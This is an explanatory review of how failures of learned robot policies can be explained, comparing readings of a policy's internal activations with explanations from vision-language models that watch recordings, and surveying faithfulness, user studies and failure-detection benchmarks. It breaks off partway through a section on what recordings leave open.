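# How robots can explain their failures from their own internal representations

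## Robot policies, internal representations and what makes an explanation faithful

A growing number of robots run on a policy, a trained neural network that turns camera images, the robot's state and an instruction into the robot's next movements. The network learns from demonstrations how to choose movements rather than following hand-written rules, so engineers can't trace a failure to a line of code. Researchers trying to explain these failures look for the reason in the network's internal representations, which are the information about the scene, the task and the coming movement encoded in its intermediate values while the robot runs.

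*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to put a black bowl on a plate. The arm comes down and the gripper closes short of the bowl. A video shows this, but not whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or had the position right and closed the gripper too early. The two faults need different repairs. If the policy misjudged the position, an engineer would check the camera and add demonstrations with the bowl in more places. If the gripper closed too early, the engineer would check the timing of the gripper commands in the demonstrations, and adding more bowl positions might change nothing.

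As shorthand, a policy has "misjudged" the position if its internal numbers encode a wrong one, and it has "decided" to close if they already encode the closing command.

### How a policy computes a movement

A policy works in a loop. The network receives a camera frame and outputs a movement, which changes the scene a little before the next frame comes in. An attempt lasts from the starting scene until the robot succeeds or reaches a step limit. Each frame reflects the results of earlier errors, so small errors can add up.

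Most policies in this literature are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take an instruction in words and output robot actions. They are built on a model pretrained on images and text. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes one of the simplest designs. The network cuts the camera image into patches, and two vision encoders turn each patch into a vector. A small network called a projector then maps these vectors into the space that the language model uses for words. The patches and words form one sequence, whose elements are called positions, or tokens. A language model with seven billion parameters processes this sequence layer by layer. Each layer updates the vector at one position using the vectors at other positions, so the model can connect the word "bowl" with the patches that show the bowl.

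OpenVLA produces a movement the same way a language model produces the next word. Its designers divided the range of each of the seven action numbers (three for shifting the hand, three for turning it, one for the gripper) into 256 bins and overwrote the 256 least used entries of the model's vocabulary with these bins. A movement is therefore seven "words", and if the gripper closes too early, one of those words is wrong.

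Other VLAs add an action expert, a separate part that produces the movements, fed by the image-and-language part (the backbone). Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, joined a backbone of three billion parameters to an expert of 300 million. Images and words go through the backbone; the robot's joint angles and the coming actions go through the expert. The expert computes a chunk of 50 movements at once, and it does so without bins. It starts from random noise and refines the whole chunk in ten steps:

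A(τ + 0.1) = A(τ) + 0.1 · v(A(τ), o)

Here A(τ) is the unfinished chunk, τ runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (finished movements), o is the observation, and v is the correction the expert computes from A(τ) and o. This procedure is called flow matching. The backbone's results for the images and words do not change during the ten steps, so the robot computes them once and reuses them.

*VLAFlow* (2026) keeps this layout. Its expert still does not encode the images again and relies on what several layers of the backbone have computed. In the bowl example, the backbone may therefore already contain a wrong position, or it may contain the right position and the expert may still turn it into an early closure.

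### Activations and superposition

An activation is the vector of numbers that one layer produces at one position. It has 4,096 coordinates at the OpenVLA layer that Ahmed and colleagues studied. In π0.5, a successor of π0, it has 2,048 in the backbone and 1,024 in the action expert. Activations at the image patches mostly represent the scene, and those at the action positions mostly represent the coming action. The division is not strict, since Ahmed and colleagues read facts such as "the bowl is grasped" at the last word of the instruction and at the first action position.

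A third possible cause of the bowl failure is that the policy may have replayed a path to old coordinates, in which case neither its estimate of the bowl's position nor its timing would be the root cause. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) recorded activations of π0.5 during one task and wrote them into the action expert while the camera showed another scene. In 99.6% of 1,968 attempts, the arm followed the path of the recorded task. They repeated the replay on a physical arm after moving the block 10 to 15 cm from its recorded place. In all 50 runs the hand went to the old place, where it picked up the wrong block if one was there and otherwise closed on nothing. Because the researchers forced the replay, these runs don't show how often a policy does this by itself. Such replay would fit the known fragility of VLAs. Grant and colleagues cite tests on LIBERO,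 a set of simulated tabletop tasks, in which moving the objects slightly reduced the success rate of both OpenVLA and π0 to zero.

An activation is harder to interpret than to record, because a single coordinate rarely corresponds to anything a person could name. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) introduced. A network can represent more quantities than it has coordinates if it gives each quantity a direction in the space of activations and lets the directions overlap. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest interesting case, three quantities in two coordinates, with the directions 120 degrees apart. In the bowl task, the three quantities could be "gripper near the bowl", with direction (1, 0), "bowl grasped", with direction (−0.5, 0.87), and "gripper closes next", with direction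 (−0.5, −0.87). The activation is the sum of the directions of the quantities that are on. We can read a quantity back by multiplying the activation by that quantity's direction, coordinate by coordinate, adding the products, and setting the sum to zero if it is negative.

| What is on | Activation | Reading: near | Reading: grasped | Reading: closes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the bowl | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
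| Bowl grasped | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Closes next | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Near the bowl and closes next | (0.5, −0.87) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first coordinate is −0.5 both when the bowl is grasped and when the gripper is about to close, so that coordinate alone cannot distinguish the two states, but the readings along the directions can. The last two rows show that when two quantities are on at once, they weaken each other's readings, and when all three are on, the readings are the same as when none are. A network can still use this scheme if few quantities are on at any one time.

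Coordinates can be meaningless even without superposition. Shi and colleagues note that two quantities represented along perpendicular directions, with plenty of room for both, also mix in every coordinate once those directions are rotated by 45 degrees. *Toy Models of Superposition* leaves open how much of its result carries over from tiny networks to real ones. Whether or not a policy uses superposition, someone reading it needs to look for directions, which methods such as sparse autoencoders are designed to find.

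Ahmed and colleagues searched for single coordinates that were high almost only when one checkable fact was true, with precision of at least 0.9 on attempts not used to choose the fact. They found none in OpenVLA. In the action expert of another policy, LingBot-VLA, on a pot-lifting task, coordinates passed for 25 facts about the coming movement but only 4 about the situation. This makes sense because the action expert is close to the output, where much of the activation follows the action. Facts about the situation, such as whether the gripper is near the bowl, stay spread across coordinates.

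### Robots that plan with symbols

These problems don't arise in the same form with a planner-based robot. A programmer supplies a model of the task: the available actions, the conditions that must hold before each one (its preconditions) and the changes it brings about. A planning program then searches for a sequence of actions that leads to the goal. Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, point out that much of the material for an explanation is already available. The model is explicit, each run leaves a trace of observations and actions, and if an action cannot go ahead, an existing checking program can identify the precondition that failed.

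Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, simulated a kitchen robot of this type. Its named actions include "findgrasp", which looks for possible gripper poses, and "grasp", which moves the arm into the pose and closes the gripper. The robot also stores coordinates for every object. If the gripper closed short of a bowl, an engineer could compare the bowl's stored position with its real one. A large difference would mean the robot had misjudged the position, and a small one would mean the grasp was at fault. An earlier paper, *Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020), pairs such internal causes with sentences for the user. Two of these causes, the robot being lost and its motors malfunctioning, both leave it unable to reach an object and look much alike from outside.

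A person can read a symbol and check it, but no label marks the bowl among OpenVLA's 4,096 coordinates. Symbols can still be wrong about the world, and Fox and colleagues warn that a planner's own terms, such as an estimated distance to the goal, are useless to most people who ask why the robot did something.

Research on explanation began with symbolic systems. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018) traces it to the expert systems of early AI and to planners whose explanations mostly helped specialists with debugging; explanations for everyday users came later. Das and colleagues extended the work to explaining mid-plan failures to people with no training in robotics. Learned policies lack the explicit symbols that these explanations relied on. One approach, used in *REFLECT* (2023), is to have a language model explain the failure from a summary of what the robot experienced,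 without looking inside the policy. Another is to recover symbols from the policy's internal representations. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) trained small classifiers to read object relations and action states from OpenVLA's layers, mostly with accuracy above 0.90, and passed the results to a symbolic control system that monitored the robot as it ran. The 2026 work on the bowl failure also takes this second approach.

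### Plausible, correct and faithful

A planner's explanation uses the same symbols that the program used, but a learned policy lacks that link, and its explanation can go wrong in more ways. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties that researchers had often conflated. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it correctly describes what in the model produced the behaviour. A third property is whether the explanation is correct about what happened on the table. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) makes a similar distinction for models that answer questions about images, where a sound argument for the right answer may not describe how the model reached it.

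In an example attempt where all the facts are known, the gripper closed three centimetres short and never touched the bowl. The policy's activations represented the right position, but the policy issued the closing command too early. Afterwards, the activations wrongly represented "bowl grasped", which made the arm lift. An explanation of this failure can have one or two of the three properties without the rest, in six possible combinations.

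| Explanation | Plausible | Correct about the event | Faithful to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The gripper closed short because the policy had the bowl in the wrong place." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "The gripper closed short although the policy had the bowl in the right place." | No, to most people | Yes | Yes |
| "The arm went up because the bowl was in the gripper," told to someone who was not there | Yes | No | Yes |
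| The same sentence, told to someone who saw the bowl stay on the table | No | No | Yes |
| "The bowl slipped out because its rim is smooth." | Yes | No | No |
| "The gripper closed short because the plate was white." | No | Yes | No |

The first row is dangerous for an engineer, who would collect data on new bowl positions and then see the failure return. Das and colleagues criticised explanations trained on laypeople's descriptions of behaviour for the same reason, saying they cannot distinguish a grasp that failed because the arm could not reach the object from one that failed because something hid it.

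The case in the third row also occurs in practice. On a physical robot that had to put a lid on a pot, Ahmed and colleagues found that internal signals for holding the lid came on briefly in attempts where the hand had never grasped it, and the written notes confused failing to grasp the lid with failing to place it. They found the same gap with OpenVLA. Between 85 and 89% of the language model's answers about the grasp, the hold, the placing and the motion matched the record of the policy's internal signals, but the notes named the right type of failure, as judged by the simulator, in only 15 of 48 cases. A mechanical rule applied to the same record did about as well, so most of the errors probably come from the limits of what the record covers, and few from the writing.

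Even a note that matches the record may not be faithful, because the policy may not use what the record contains. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a network on six levels. The lowest requires only that some quantity be present in the activations, so that someone reading them can guess "near the bowl" better than someone without them. The fifth requires an intervention showing that changing the quantity changes the behaviour through the claimed pathway. The sixth, which they call mechanistic faithfulness, requires the account to predict what the network will do under changes that nobody used to build the account.

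People cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who could tell whether it was true of the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Measuring whether users do better with explanations doesn't test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the outputs with more sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though every highlight would misrepresent how the model worked. They also expect no method to be faithful everywhere, so they ask how faithful a method is for a particular model, task and set of inputs. A robot's failure reports might be trustworthy only for missed grasps under one policy.

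There is no agreed measure of faithfulness yet. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers still use indirect tests that rest on different assumptions, and the results can vary by task or model.

An explanation of the bowl failure can draw on four sources:

- An observer, human or model, works from the video or the logs and sees none of the activations.
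- The policy's own words are text that the network itself generates about its action. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that such self-explanations by language models favour the plausible, and some policies, VLAFlow's among them, generate no text at all while the robot runs.
- The image regions that drove the action can show whether the closing command depended on the bowl or on something beside it.
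- The activations can show whether "near the bowl" was on when the closing command appeared, provided that someone has found the right directions and tested that the policy acts on them.

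## What a failure report should contain, and for whom

People read failure reports for different reasons. When the gripper closes short of the bowl, a bystander may want to get the robot going again, an engineer may want to fix the policy, and an investigator may have to establish what happened if, for example, the robot broke something.

The three reports below describe the example attempt from the previous section, in which the policy had the bowl's position right but issued the closing command too early. The step numbers are made up. The bystander's report has to make sense to someone who knows nothing about the robot:

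> The robot tried to pick up the black bowl but closed its hand before reaching it. The bowl is still on the table, and you don't need to move it. Press the reset button to let the robot try again. If it misses a second time, call the operator.

The engineer needs to know what to change:

> The closing command appeared in the activations at step 61, while "gripper near the bowl" was still off. The bowl position in the activations was within 5 mm of the real one. From step 66, "bowl grasped" was on and the arm lifted, although the gripper was empty. I suggest checking the timing of the gripper commands in the demonstrations before recording new bowl positions.

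The investigator has to be able to check every statement, so this report separates recordings from inferences and lists the causes that nobody has ruled out:

> The recorded data show that the gripper closed at step 63, 3 cm from the bowl, without contact. The activations suggest that the policy encoded the bowl's position correctly but issued the closing command early. This evidence does not rule out that the policy replayed a path from its training. The camera frames, the activations and the policy version are stored with this report.

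A model that watches the video could write most of the bystander's report. The other two need the activations.

### What non-experts need in order to help

Most of the evidence on how explanations help people concerns bystanders. For *Explainable AI for System Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova tested explanations using the simulated kitchen robot described earlier, which plans with symbols. They recruited 45 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and split them into three groups. Everyone watched three successful runs and then twelve failures. After each failure, they identified the failed action and a remedy.

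One group received no explanation. Another read a sentence that named only the failed action, such as the robot "could not move its arm to the desired object". The last group read the same sentence with context added, such as "because the desired object is too far away". Both kinds of sentence helped people identify the failed action and a remedy, but people who got the context found significantly more correct remedies than those who got only the action. This makes sense, because the short sentence was the same whether the object was too far away or too close to other objects, and those problems need different remedies.

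The short sentences also made people more confident that they had named the right action, but only the sentences with context both raised that confidence and made finding a remedy feel significantly easier.

In 2021 Das and colleagues ran a larger study with 80 people. They excluded ten who diagnosed every failure correctly without help, since these were probably not novices. The remaining 70 were in five groups. Everyone first diagnosed six failures with no explanation and then twelve more with the kind of explanation their group received. Some explanations now also included history, the last action the robot had completed. For a hidden object, the fullest explanation was that the robot had finished scanning, had not found the object, and had something blocking its view.

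The researchers measured how much each person improved between the two rounds. The table gives p-values, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect.

| Comparison | Finding the cause | Finding a remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Context against no explanation | p = 0.001 | p = 0.007 |
| Context against action only | p = 0.014 | No significant gain reported |
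| History against no explanation | p = 0.003 | p = 0.006 |

The 2021 study found a clear advantage of context over the bare action for causes, but the evidence for remedies comes from the 2020 study. With only 13 to 15 people in each group, the 2021 study could easily have missed a modest effect.

The bowl failure most resembles what Das and colleagues call internal faults, such as a robot being lost, because nothing in the scene shows the cause. For these faults, compared with no explanation, explanations with both context and history helped people find the cause (p = 0.002) and the remedy (p = 0.044). When the cause was visible in the scene, the same explanations helped people find it, but no kind of explanation significantly improved their remedies.

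Das and colleagues then trained a network to write the full sentences from the robot's state, including distances, speeds and the status of each action. Ten trained versions produced exactly the right sentence in 82% of cases on average in an office that was not in the training data. In a second experiment with 41 people, the best version's sentences helped people find the cause about as well as handwritten ones did. People also identified remedies better than with no explanation, but this difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). The paper does not report separately how people did when the network's sentence was wrong, so it is unclear whether they followed false explanations.

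These explanations all came from known system states, because the researchers had planted each fault and the robot's program recorded which action had failed. The studies therefore show how much a true explanation helps a non-expert, but not that anyone can get one from a learned policy.

A true explanation can also fail because the reader doesn't know the words in it. Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, had 62 people write requests for help on behalf of a robot in a computer game. Other players then tried to carry out the requests, some with labels for the robot's parts, the rooms or the controls, depending on the task, and some without. For 321 requests given to both kinds of player, those with labels succeeded 76.9% of the time and those without 60.1%, even though the writers knew what information a player might lack. The gap remained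 in a follow-up in which language models wrote the requests (73.9% against 57.5%). The result held in most statistical checks, though not in a comparison of each player's overall success rate (p = 0.076).

The gap was largest in a repair task where the parts had invented names such as "Vornak", which the players without labels could not look up. These players did better when the request also described the part's colour or shape. A report for a bystander should therefore refer to "the black bowl next to the plate" and never to "target object 2".

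### Model reconciliation

Readers know different things, so the same report can be too long for one person and leave out the key fact for another. Model reconciliation is a method for choosing what to tell a particular person. It treats an explanation as a correction to that person's beliefs about the task, chosen so that the robot's behaviour then makes sense to them.

The 2017 paper that introduced the idea, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, uses the example of Fetch, a wheeled robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its body before it drives, or it may topple over. To move a block, Fetch plans four actions: pick up, tuck, move, put down. Tucking also lowers the body. Someone who doesn't know about the risk of toppling would expect three actions and wonder why the robot tucks its arm. If each action costs 1, the robot's plan costs 4 and the person believes that a plan costing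 3 would work. The explanation adds one fact to the person's beliefs, that moving requires a tucked arm. The cheapest plan the person can now think of also costs 4, so the robot's plan no longer looks wasteful. In general, an explanation is complete if

C(π, M′) = C*(M′)

Here π is the robot's plan, M′ is the person's model of the task after the explanation, C is the cost of π in M′, and C* is the lowest cost of any plan in M′.

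The person still doesn't know that moving requires a lowered body, or that tucking lowers it. Listing every difference between the two models would also be complete, but much longer. With the short explanation, though, the robot's plan will look wrong again if the person later learns only that the body must be low, because the plan has no separate step for lowering it. The paper calls an explanation monotonic if no remaining difference between the models can undo it in this way. The shortest complete explanation is usually enough for a bystander, but an investigator, who will learn more about the robot, needs a monotonic one.

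In the Fetch example the person's model is the one that needs correcting, whereas after a failure it may be the robot's. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, allow corrections in both directions. Their robot is an arm on a wheelchair for people with severe motor impairments. A user might ask why it can't grasp the "greenish cup". A language model matches the user's words to the robot's own records and checks these in order:

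1. whether the robot knows this type of object
2. whether the action is in fact possible right now
3. whether the robot currently locates such an object in the scene
4. whether a missing condition blocks the action, or the robot never learned it

The system explains the first mismatch it finds. If the robot refuses to act because its record lists the microwave as closed, the user can reply that it is open, and the system corrects the record.

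Besch and colleagues also tested whether common sense alone could explain such failures, without the robot's records. They prepared 40 test cases, each with a camera image, the robot's matching records and a user's question, and ran each case three times. With the records, the system was right in 100% of the cases where an object was missing from the robot's model of the scene, 79% of those where an action lacked a condition, and 78% of those that asked for a way to recover. They then gave the same vision-language model the image, the question and a general description of the robot, but not its records. Accuracy was considerably lower for all three kinds of case, even though the prompt for explanations listed the two possible types of cause.

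Many of the remaining errors came from odd names in the records. The robot stored a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes misread as an IKEA bag. A short dictionary of such names raised accuracy on missing conditions from 79% to 92%. The same problem can arise when people name the internal features of a policy.

The drop without the records is unsurprising, since a photo of an open microwave can't show that the robot has recorded it as closed. The test was small and no users have tried the explanations yet, but the result supports reading the robot's internal state when a false belief caused the failure. For a learned policy, that information would have to come from its activations. Correcting it would be harder, because a user can't overwrite a wrong bowl position in the activations as they can in a record.

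### Convincing but false explanations

None of these studies was designed to test what happens when a convincing explanation is false. The closest evidence is about language models. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high-school graduates eight science and maths problems with an AI's answers, which most participants could not check themselves because the problems were too hard. Half the answers were wrong. Five groups of 25 people saw different kinds of explanation or none.

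An explanation that argued only for the answer raised the share of correct answers people accepted from 61% to 75%. The paper's accuracy figures imply that it also raised the share of wrong answers they accepted, from about 53% to 58%. When the explanation argued both for and against the answer, people accepted 68% of the correct answers and only about 47% of the wrong ones. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the five-point rise represents about five judgements, and the harm from one-sided explanations is less certain than the paper's title suggests. The evidence that including counterarguments helps looks somewhat stronger. A report on the bowl failure could therefore give the evidence against an early closure as well as the evidence for it.

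Recent robot studies have mostly measured trust. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate that declined to help immediately. Trust fell by a similar amount whether or not the robot explained itself, but recovered better over time when the robot gave an explanation. Trust can also recover without one. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026), people watched videos of a robot and bet money on either the robot or a coin toss. After a failure, later successes restored their willingness to rely on the robot. We can't tell from either result whether people understood the failure, and a false explanation might restore trust just as well as a true one.

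No user study appears to have tested failure explanations drawn from a robot policy's activations, whether true or false. Ahmed and colleagues compared their notes with the policy's internal record and with the simulator, but did not report testing the notes with readers. Researchers could test this directly by giving engineers reports on failures with known causes, stating the wrong cause in some of them, and counting how often the engineers chose the wrong repair.

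### The contents of a report

Until such a test exists, the studies above support a report with six entries. The bystander's version can leave out the third and fourth.

| Entry | What to include |
|---|---|
| What the robot attempted | The instruction, the last step it completed, and the objects described by how they look and where they are |
| When it went wrong | The failure onset, and separately the step at which anyone or anything noticed |
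| What the policy represented | The relevant state concepts, such as "gripper near the bowl", worded as the policy's internal state and not as facts about the table |
| What the policy decided | The decision concepts that were on at the time, such as "gripper closes next" |
| How sure the report is | How often reports of this kind have been right for this policy and task, the evidence against the stated cause, and other causes still open |
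| What the reader can do | One action within the reader's power: reset the robot, check certain demonstrations, or examine certain recordings |

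## Failure explanations from a model that watches the robot

The most common way to explain a robot's failure is to give a recording of the attempt to a separate model and ask what went wrong. The separate model is usually a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and outputs text. Its output is an observer explanation because the model is not given any of the policy's activations.

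### From a recording to an explanation

Hosseinzadeh, Wong and Dayoub (2026), in *KITE*, describe a typical pipeline. KITE prepares the evidence for an ordinary VLM and needs no training of its own. For the bowl failure, it would work as follows:

1. **Select frames.** The program measures how much the picture moves between frames and keeps up to eight, mostly from moments when the movement peaks.
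2. **Describe the scene.** An object detector draws labelled boxes around the gripper, the bowl and the plate, and a second model estimates which of them are closer to the camera. The program uses this to draw a rough map of the table from above.
3. **Describe the changes.** For each pair of neighbouring frames, the program records whether the gripper seems to have gained or lost contact with the nearest object.
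4. **Ask for a verdict and a cause.** The VLM receives the frames, the maps, a description of the robot and a question, such as whether the robot failed, in which frame, or why.
5. **Ask for a correction.** The VLM proposes one change to the plan, such as repeating the grasp, and one to the movement, such as lowering the hand further before closing it.

This evidence can leave out a lot. For example, KITE has no touch sensor, so its third step compares the gripper's box with the object's box. It records a gain if their overlap (the shared area divided by the total area they cover) rises by at least 0.1 and the distance between their centres falls by at least 0.15. The reverse counts as a loss, and anything else as stable.

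Suppose the overlap rises from 0.05 to 0.20 as the gripper comes down, and the distance falls from 0.40 to 0.20. KITE records a gain because the two boxes overlap in the picture, even though the gripper is still 3 cm from the bowl. When the empty gripper lifts, KITE records a loss. A robot that grasped the bowl and then dropped it could produce the same two entries, so the VLM would have to use the frames to tell the two failures apart. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues describe this signal as a coarse trend, not a measurement of contact. They also warn that selecting frames by movement can miss failures that are very brief or involve little motion.

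### Training observers on failures

*REFLECT* (2023) had a language model reason over a summary of the robot's sensor records. *I Can Tell What I am Doing* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) also used a language model to narrate such records, partly to help people analyse failures. A summary can leave out a small visual detail that determines whether a grasp worked, so other researchers trained vision-language models (VLMs) on the images themselves.

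AHA, a VLM from 2025, learned from simulated failures paired with written explanations. Its developers produced the failures by disturbing a scripted robot in set ways, such as by keeping its gripper from closing. In *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) object that this amounts to sorting failures into fixed categories, whereas real failures are subtler and often combine several problems.

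Their own model, ARMOR, learns to write free-form explanations. A warehouse robot's logs often show whether an attempt succeeded, but a person has to write down why it failed. ARMOR therefore trains on many attempts that have only a verdict and on a smaller number that also have an explanation. It produces a verdict and an explanation, takes both back as input, and revises them for up to four rounds. It runs three such chains and keeps the one with the lowest score:

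C = H(verdict) + 0.1 · H(explanation)

H is entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty. It is low when the model gives nearly all the probability to one answer. ARMOR therefore chooses the answer with the lowest uncertainty, weighting the verdict most heavily.

Qi and colleagues tested ARMOR on two simulated datasets and two from real warehouses. Half the attempts in each test were failures, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored how well ARMOR's explanations matched the reference explanations, where 1 is the best score.

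| Test data | Training attempts with a verdict only | Training attempts with an explanation | Correct verdicts | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLBench (simulated) | 8,000 | 1,000 | 91.7% | 0.72 |
| ManiSkill (simulated) | 8,000, from RLBench | 600 | 99.0% | 0.67 |
| Sparrow (warehouse) | 3,000 | 600 | 73.3% | 0.50 |
| ARMBench (warehouse) | 3,000, from Sparrow | 600 | 72.5% | 0.70 |

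ARMOR's verdicts were much less accurate on the ARMBench warehouse videos, and its explanations there were not always better than those of a model that hadn't been trained for the task. Claude 3.7, with three worked examples in its prompt, scored 0.69 for its explanations, almost as high as ARMOR. Claude also judged the explanations, which might have favoured it, but a measure based on shared words also showed a near tie.

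The revisions raised ARMOR's explanation score on RLBench from 0.48 to 0.72. Qi and colleagues observed that the explanation usually changed to fit the verdict, which tends to be more reliable. This helps when the verdict is right, but a wrong verdict could lead to a consistent explanation of a failure that never happened.

### Failures made from successful attempts

Real failures are slow to collect and can be unsafe, so much of the training data comes from successes that researchers have altered. Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Cross-Environment Failure Reasoning Data for Vision-Language Robotic Manipulation*, built more than 30,000 training examples this way, about half of them successes, and used them to train a VLM called Guardian.

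In the simulator they could change the movement itself. They took a successful attempt, picked one step at random, and altered it in one of four ways:

- the gripper reaches the right place but does not close
- the robot handles the right object but leaves it in the wrong place or state
- the robot handles the wrong object
- the gripper closes but misses the object because its position is slightly off

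They could not change the movement in a real recording, so they changed the instruction or the images instead. In some examples they kept the images and rewrote the instruction, so that a robot correctly picking up a spoon appears to have failed to pick up a cup. In others they replaced the final image with the first one, so that nothing seems to have happened. They also made faulty plans by removing steps, reordering them or adding contradictions.

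A larger VLM then wrote step-by-step reasoning for each example, and Guardian learned from this reasoning. The VLM's prompt already contained the reason for the failure, so it did not have to work out the reason itself.

This method gives every failure a known cause with little effort, but it limits the causes a model can learn. The bowl failure would fall under the last of the four types, a missed grasp due to inaccurate positioning. That label describes where the gripper was, but not the early closing command that caused the miss. No altered script contains that cause, because a script has no internal representation of the bowl that could be right while the movement is wrong.

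The real images also contain no near misses, because both changes start from a recording in which the robot succeeded. All of Guardian's training examples of a near miss therefore come from the simulator.

To check how realistic their synthetic failures were, Pacaud and colleagues ran a robot policy on 92 simulated tasks and labelled three failures per task by hand. The mix of failure types was similar to the one in their synthetic data. This supports their choice of visible failure types, at least for that policy in simulation, but it doesn't show whether the failures had similar causes.

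I-FailSense, another model trained to watch the robot, relies even more on examples with mismatched instructions. Pacaud and colleagues note that its data mostly shows robots doing something other than what they were told, with few errors of fine control. A model trained on such data might learn to detect when a robot chooses the wrong object but still miss a gripper that closes before reaching the right one.

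### How often observers judge success correctly

An explanation of a failure is only useful if there was a failure. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested whether 13 models could tell if a robot had succeeded, given the instruction and a recording of the attempt. The 2,197 attempts came from 14 public sources, 12 real and two simulated. About three quarters of the failures occurred naturally rather than being staged or edited.

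FailBench scores models by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures and the share of successes that a model recognises. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0.5. RoboFAC-7B, which was trained on a large set of questions about robot failures called RoboFAC, scored 0.53 on FailBench's sample of RoboFAC videos. It recognised all 30 failures but only 2 of the 30 successes. Its published accuracy of 80.6% came from a test in which 79.7% of the attempts were failures, so answering "failure" every time would have scored almost as well.

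The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77, so roughly one in four of its verdicts was wrong. It dates from 2025, and newer models may do better. Its scores ranged from 0.90 on the RoboFAC videos to 0.60 on recordings of parts being assembled, where success depends on precise contact. No model scored above 0.60 on the assembly recordings, and the average across models was 0.52.

The bowl failure is probably a hard case for an observer. Navasardyan and colleagues looked through some of the errors by hand and found that models usually noticed when a robot handled the wrong object, but usually missed slipping grasps and grippers that closed on nothing. They did not count these cases, so the pattern is only an impression.

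One error closely resembles the bowl failure. A robot had to put grapes in a box, but its gripper never closed. In one camera view the grapes appeared to be in the gripper, but two others showed them still on the table. The model Gemma 4 received all three views and classified the attempt as a success. In another recording, a robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, and Gemma's reasoning described the apple as clearly visible inside the bowl. An explanation based on such an observation would already be wrong about what happened before it addressed the cause.

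Longer reasoning was not associated with better answers. Gemma's reasoning averaged 1,868 characters for wrong answers and 1,464 for right ones. Cropping the video to the region that decides the outcome helped a little, raising Gemini's average from 0.773 to 0.797. Some of the sources also recorded force or sound, which might help in judging contact, but the test used only images.

Training specifically on failures made detectors perform worse outside their training data. All five specialised detectors in FailBench scored below the general models they were built from. Guardian almost tied with its base model (0.627 against 0.629), but only because it did well on two datasets from its own developers. On the other eleven, Guardian scored 0.596 and its base model scored 0.639. One possible reason is that failure examples created by editing carry traces of the editing, which a detector can learn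 to recognise instead of the failure.

Real training data doesn't necessarily solve this. *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* introduced the detector ViFailback-8B and a dataset of 5,202 real attempts. In FailBench, ViFailback-8B scored about nine points below its base model, the largest drop of the five.

FailBench tests only the verdict. The closest evidence on causes is KITE's test on RoboFAC, in which models answered multiple-choice questions. The table shows the results on real videos for the VLM Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

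| Question | VLM alone | With KITE | With KITE and extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the robot fail? | 83% | 84% | 89% |
| Where in the attempt did it fail? | 72% | 74% | 77% |
| What type of failure was it? | 38% | 43% | 58% |

The result in the first row is less impressive if the test had the same share of failures that Navasardyan and colleagues report, because always answering "failure" would then score about 80%. The last row matters most for explanations, and there even the best version chose the wrong type of failure in about four out of ten cases. KITE helped far more in simulation, where it raised the share of correct verdicts from 52% to 88%.

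### The case for observer explanations

Despite these error rates, observers have advantages that activation-based methods can't easily match. They don't need access to the policy, which helps when a robot's buyer can't record its activations or an investigator has only a video. The same observer can also judge different robots, whereas a detector that reads activations is tied to one policy and its architecture.

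Observers can also name causes outside the robot. The ARMBench failures include books that fall open and packages that spill their contents. If a bowl slips because its rim is greasy, the policy may not represent the grease, in which case reading its activations would not reveal the cause. A camera might still show the rim shining or the bowl sliding out of a closed gripper.

An observer can also correct the policy's record. In the example attempt, the policy's activations encode "bowl grasped", but a camera view would show the bowl on the table.

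A robot can recover from some failures without anyone knowing their cause inside the policy, for example by repeating a missed grasp. Pacaud and colleagues added Guardian to a robot system, where it checked each plan and each completed step. If it flagged a failure, the robot could make a new plan or repeat the step. The robot completed more tasks with Guardian than without it, in simulation and in the real world.

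### What a recording leaves open

An engineer repairing the policy does need that cause, but here an observer has to guess it. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues include an explanation, written by a VLM using KITE, of why a two-armed robot failed to pick up a cup. The explanation first describes the arm above the cup without touching it, and the cup in the same place on the maps throughout. It then gives two possible causes: the robot's sensors did not detect the cup, or the gripper had a problem.

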